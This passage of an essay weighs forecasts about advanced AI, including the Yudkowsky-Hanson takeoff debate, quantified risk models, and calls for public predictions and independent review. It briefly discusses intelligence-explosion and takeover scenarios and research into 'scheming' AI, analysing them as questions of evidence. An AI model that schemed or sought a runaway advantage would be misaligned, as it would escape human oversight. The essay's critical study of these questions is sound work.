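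Both points are fair, but a list of failures alone doesn't show how accurate anyone was. Yudkowsky also had successes. In a later exchange, he gave a higher probability than Christiano did to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached it that year. Christiano better predicted how much money AI would earn and attract before reaching human level.

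The 2008 debate provides a fairer test, since two people made forecasts about the same questions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* collects the predictions they made in passing about developments before superintelligence. They look like this in late 2026:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What building powerful AI takes | large investment by many firms | a small team, perhaps with modest hardware | Hanson |
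| How AI acquires knowledge | people build up and trade a huge stock of it | a general design learns it | Yudkowsky |
| What comes first | copies of human brains | AI software | Yudkowsky |
| How ability grows | many improvements across an economy | one program rewrites itself | Hanson |
| Whether one project leaves all others far behind | no | yes, within weeks or hours | Hanson, but the main test is still to come |

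In a discussion of that post, one commenter gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on how soon AI would come and how general its design would be, and gave Hanson a clear advantage on computing power, investment and large projects that sell to the whole world. Another commenter, on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, singled out the importance of computing power as what Yudkowsky's model had failed to predict. Yudkowsky has since written that systems might reach or pass the human level through scale alone, without the self-improvement he had thought necessary, and that AI might then stay at that level for some time before an intelligence explosion.

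The record is therefore mixed, and it mostly covers the years before the event the two men were arguing about. The close competition between companies today is some evidence against a runaway leader, but Yudkowsky predicted one only after a system could improve itself without people.

Sceptics have also made poor forecasts. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov 18 years later. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* collects more recent cases. Gary Marcus (a longstanding critic of neural networks), Richard Sutton (a pioneer of reinforcement learning) and Ilya Sutskever (a co-founder of OpenAI) all declared that making models bigger had stopped working and that AGI would not come soon. The mathematical proofs of 2026 and the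 acceleration at Anthropic followed within a year.

This refutes anyone who expected progress to stall in 2026. It less clearly refutes what these three said about scale, because some of the gains came from new training methods and giving models more time to reason.

Opinion about AGI timelines has swung much more than the pace of progress. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes short forecasts in early 2025, doubt later that year, and then a sudden wave of experts in early 2026 who thought an intelligence explosion was imminent. It argues that AI became a bit more useful every month throughout this period.

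Forecasts have been most accurate when they covered a short period and something people could count. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, a summary of an article by a former sceptic, reports that predictions for 2025 by Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford were very accurate and mostly erred by underestimating AI companies' revenue. It also credits Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who projected in 2024 that spending on AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Actual spending was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion. This record is a good reason to take such people seriously about next year's revenue, but much weaker evidence for anyone's claims about what a superintelligence would want.

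### Equations and precision

Numbers can make a forecast look better supported than it is, and critics raised this early. In 2010 the LessWrong post *What I would like the SIAI to publish* asked the Singularity Institute to state its argument mathematically, with its probabilities and the reasoning behind them. It complained that outsiders could not recalculate the institute's conclusions because they had neither the variables nor the formulas. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed that such a document would be useful, but he predicted that it would support neither alarm nor complacency, because so little was known about each premise that the probability of the conclusion would be extremely uncertain. Another commenter thought that publishing rough numbers would mainly give opponents something to attack.

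Eleven years later, Carlsmith gave readers nearly what the user had asked for, with six premises, each with a probability. Anyone can replace his 40% with 10% and see the total fall to a quarter. But the total is still a judgement rather than a measurement, because all six probabilities are his own judgements.

Readers had the same argument about Forethought's simulation of a takeoff driven by software. One of them read the forty-page paper twice and objected that it looked more rigorous than the evidence for its inputs justified. For example, it estimated that better data could make learning at least 3 times and perhaps 300 times as efficient, and the reader asked why the upper figure was not three thousand or three million. Because the paper treats each factor of ten as roughly a year of progress at recent rates, replacing 300 with three million would add four years of progress to the upper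 end of its estimate. The reader feared that people who only skimmed the paper would take its formality as evidence for the forecast.

Davidson replied that the model itself was four lines of code, and that the length came from trying to estimate the inputs carefully. He agreed that his range for the limits of software should have been much wider. He also said that an earlier draft had contained more warnings, which reviewers had found excessive. After the exchange he added some qualifications and removed the word "exactly" from a description that said the paper showed how big the explosion would be. But he defended the simulation, arguing that without it he would have understood the consequences of his own assumptions less well, and nobody else could have changed those assumptions to see what happened.

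I think both were right about different things. No one can learn from an equation how fast research becomes harder, and running it thousands of times with guessed inputs only shows how much the guesses differ. The evidence in these models comes entirely from the measured inputs, such as the research effort behind each generation of chips. But equations made these arguments easier to correct. In 1998 Hanson could not find out which quantities Yudkowsky's forecast depended on, whereas readers of *Rebooting the Singularity* could correct its first draft because they could check its numbers.

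### Acting before the evidence is in

The best defence of the forum writers is that anyone who held to ordinary standards of evidence would have stayed silent until it was too late. No one has observed a machine takeover, and no one can run one as an experiment. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares the problem with aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. AI researchers lack aviation's crash records and well-understood failure modes. They also can't test a system until it fails if the failure might destroy a civilisation, so they have to work from sparse and indirect evidence.

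Waiting is also risky if alignment is hard and takes decades to solve. The forums began work on it when almost nobody else would. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Journals also move slowly. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said researchers who expect AGI within two years feel they can't stand around writing papers.

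The simple calculation that seems to support these claims multiplies a probability by the number of lives at stake. When the probabilities are guesses, it can support either switching a machine on or leaving it off, depending on which small number someone thinks of first. In the 2010 discussion, one commenter reasoned that a 0.1% chance of killing everyone on Earth was morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people for certain. Another replied that if the same machine had a 0.2% chance of saving everyone, refusing to switch it on would be just as terrible.

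The Singularity Institute's history shows the danger of acting on an untested premise. According to Garfinkel, its founders planned to build a superintelligence themselves, as quickly as possible, because they thought nothing else could protect the world from nanotechnology. The nanotechnology they feared did not arrive, and their plan had led them towards what they later considered the greatest danger. Fisher and Severini see a similar effect among AI companies today, since anyone who believes AGI will transform the world has a strong reason to build it first.

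So urgency justifies some actions much better than others. Testing models for dangerous behaviour and protecting them from theft cost relatively little and are useful even if all three premises are false. Racing to build superintelligence before someone worse does makes sense only if the premises behind it are true.

Critics want more than caution. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including independent verification of important claims. In his pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited a replication, an outside audit or an independent attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could still be as high as 28%, and the only scorer was Navaie, who wrote the code. A larger study with a second scorer is under way.

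Outside review would help most where everyone in a field shares the same hopes and fears. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compared studies of "scheming" AI with experiments from the 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language. They warned that in both cases, people who badly want to find something may see too much in ambiguous behaviour. Journals are one source of outside review, but some overworked referees in machine learning now pass their reviewing on to ChatGPT, and a hostile reader with access to the data may be more useful than two tired referees.

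The critics' easiest demand to meet is for public predictions. Yudkowsky proposed something close to this in 2013, but he has been reluctant to name dates or give probabilities because he fears his stated numbers would be worse than his intuitions. He may be right about that, but other people can't check his intuitions.

Written predictions also let others see whether people change their minds. Suppose one person gives the fast takeoff premise a 50% chance and another gives it 5%. Both agree in advance that some result, such as steadily accelerating progress on a fixed supply of computing power, is twice as likely if the premise is true. If that result occurs, they should raise their estimates to about 67% and 10%. They will still disagree, but anyone can check whether each of them updated. Similarly, people who said in 2025 that progress was over should be able to say how far the proofs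 of 2026 have changed their estimate, and what would change it again.
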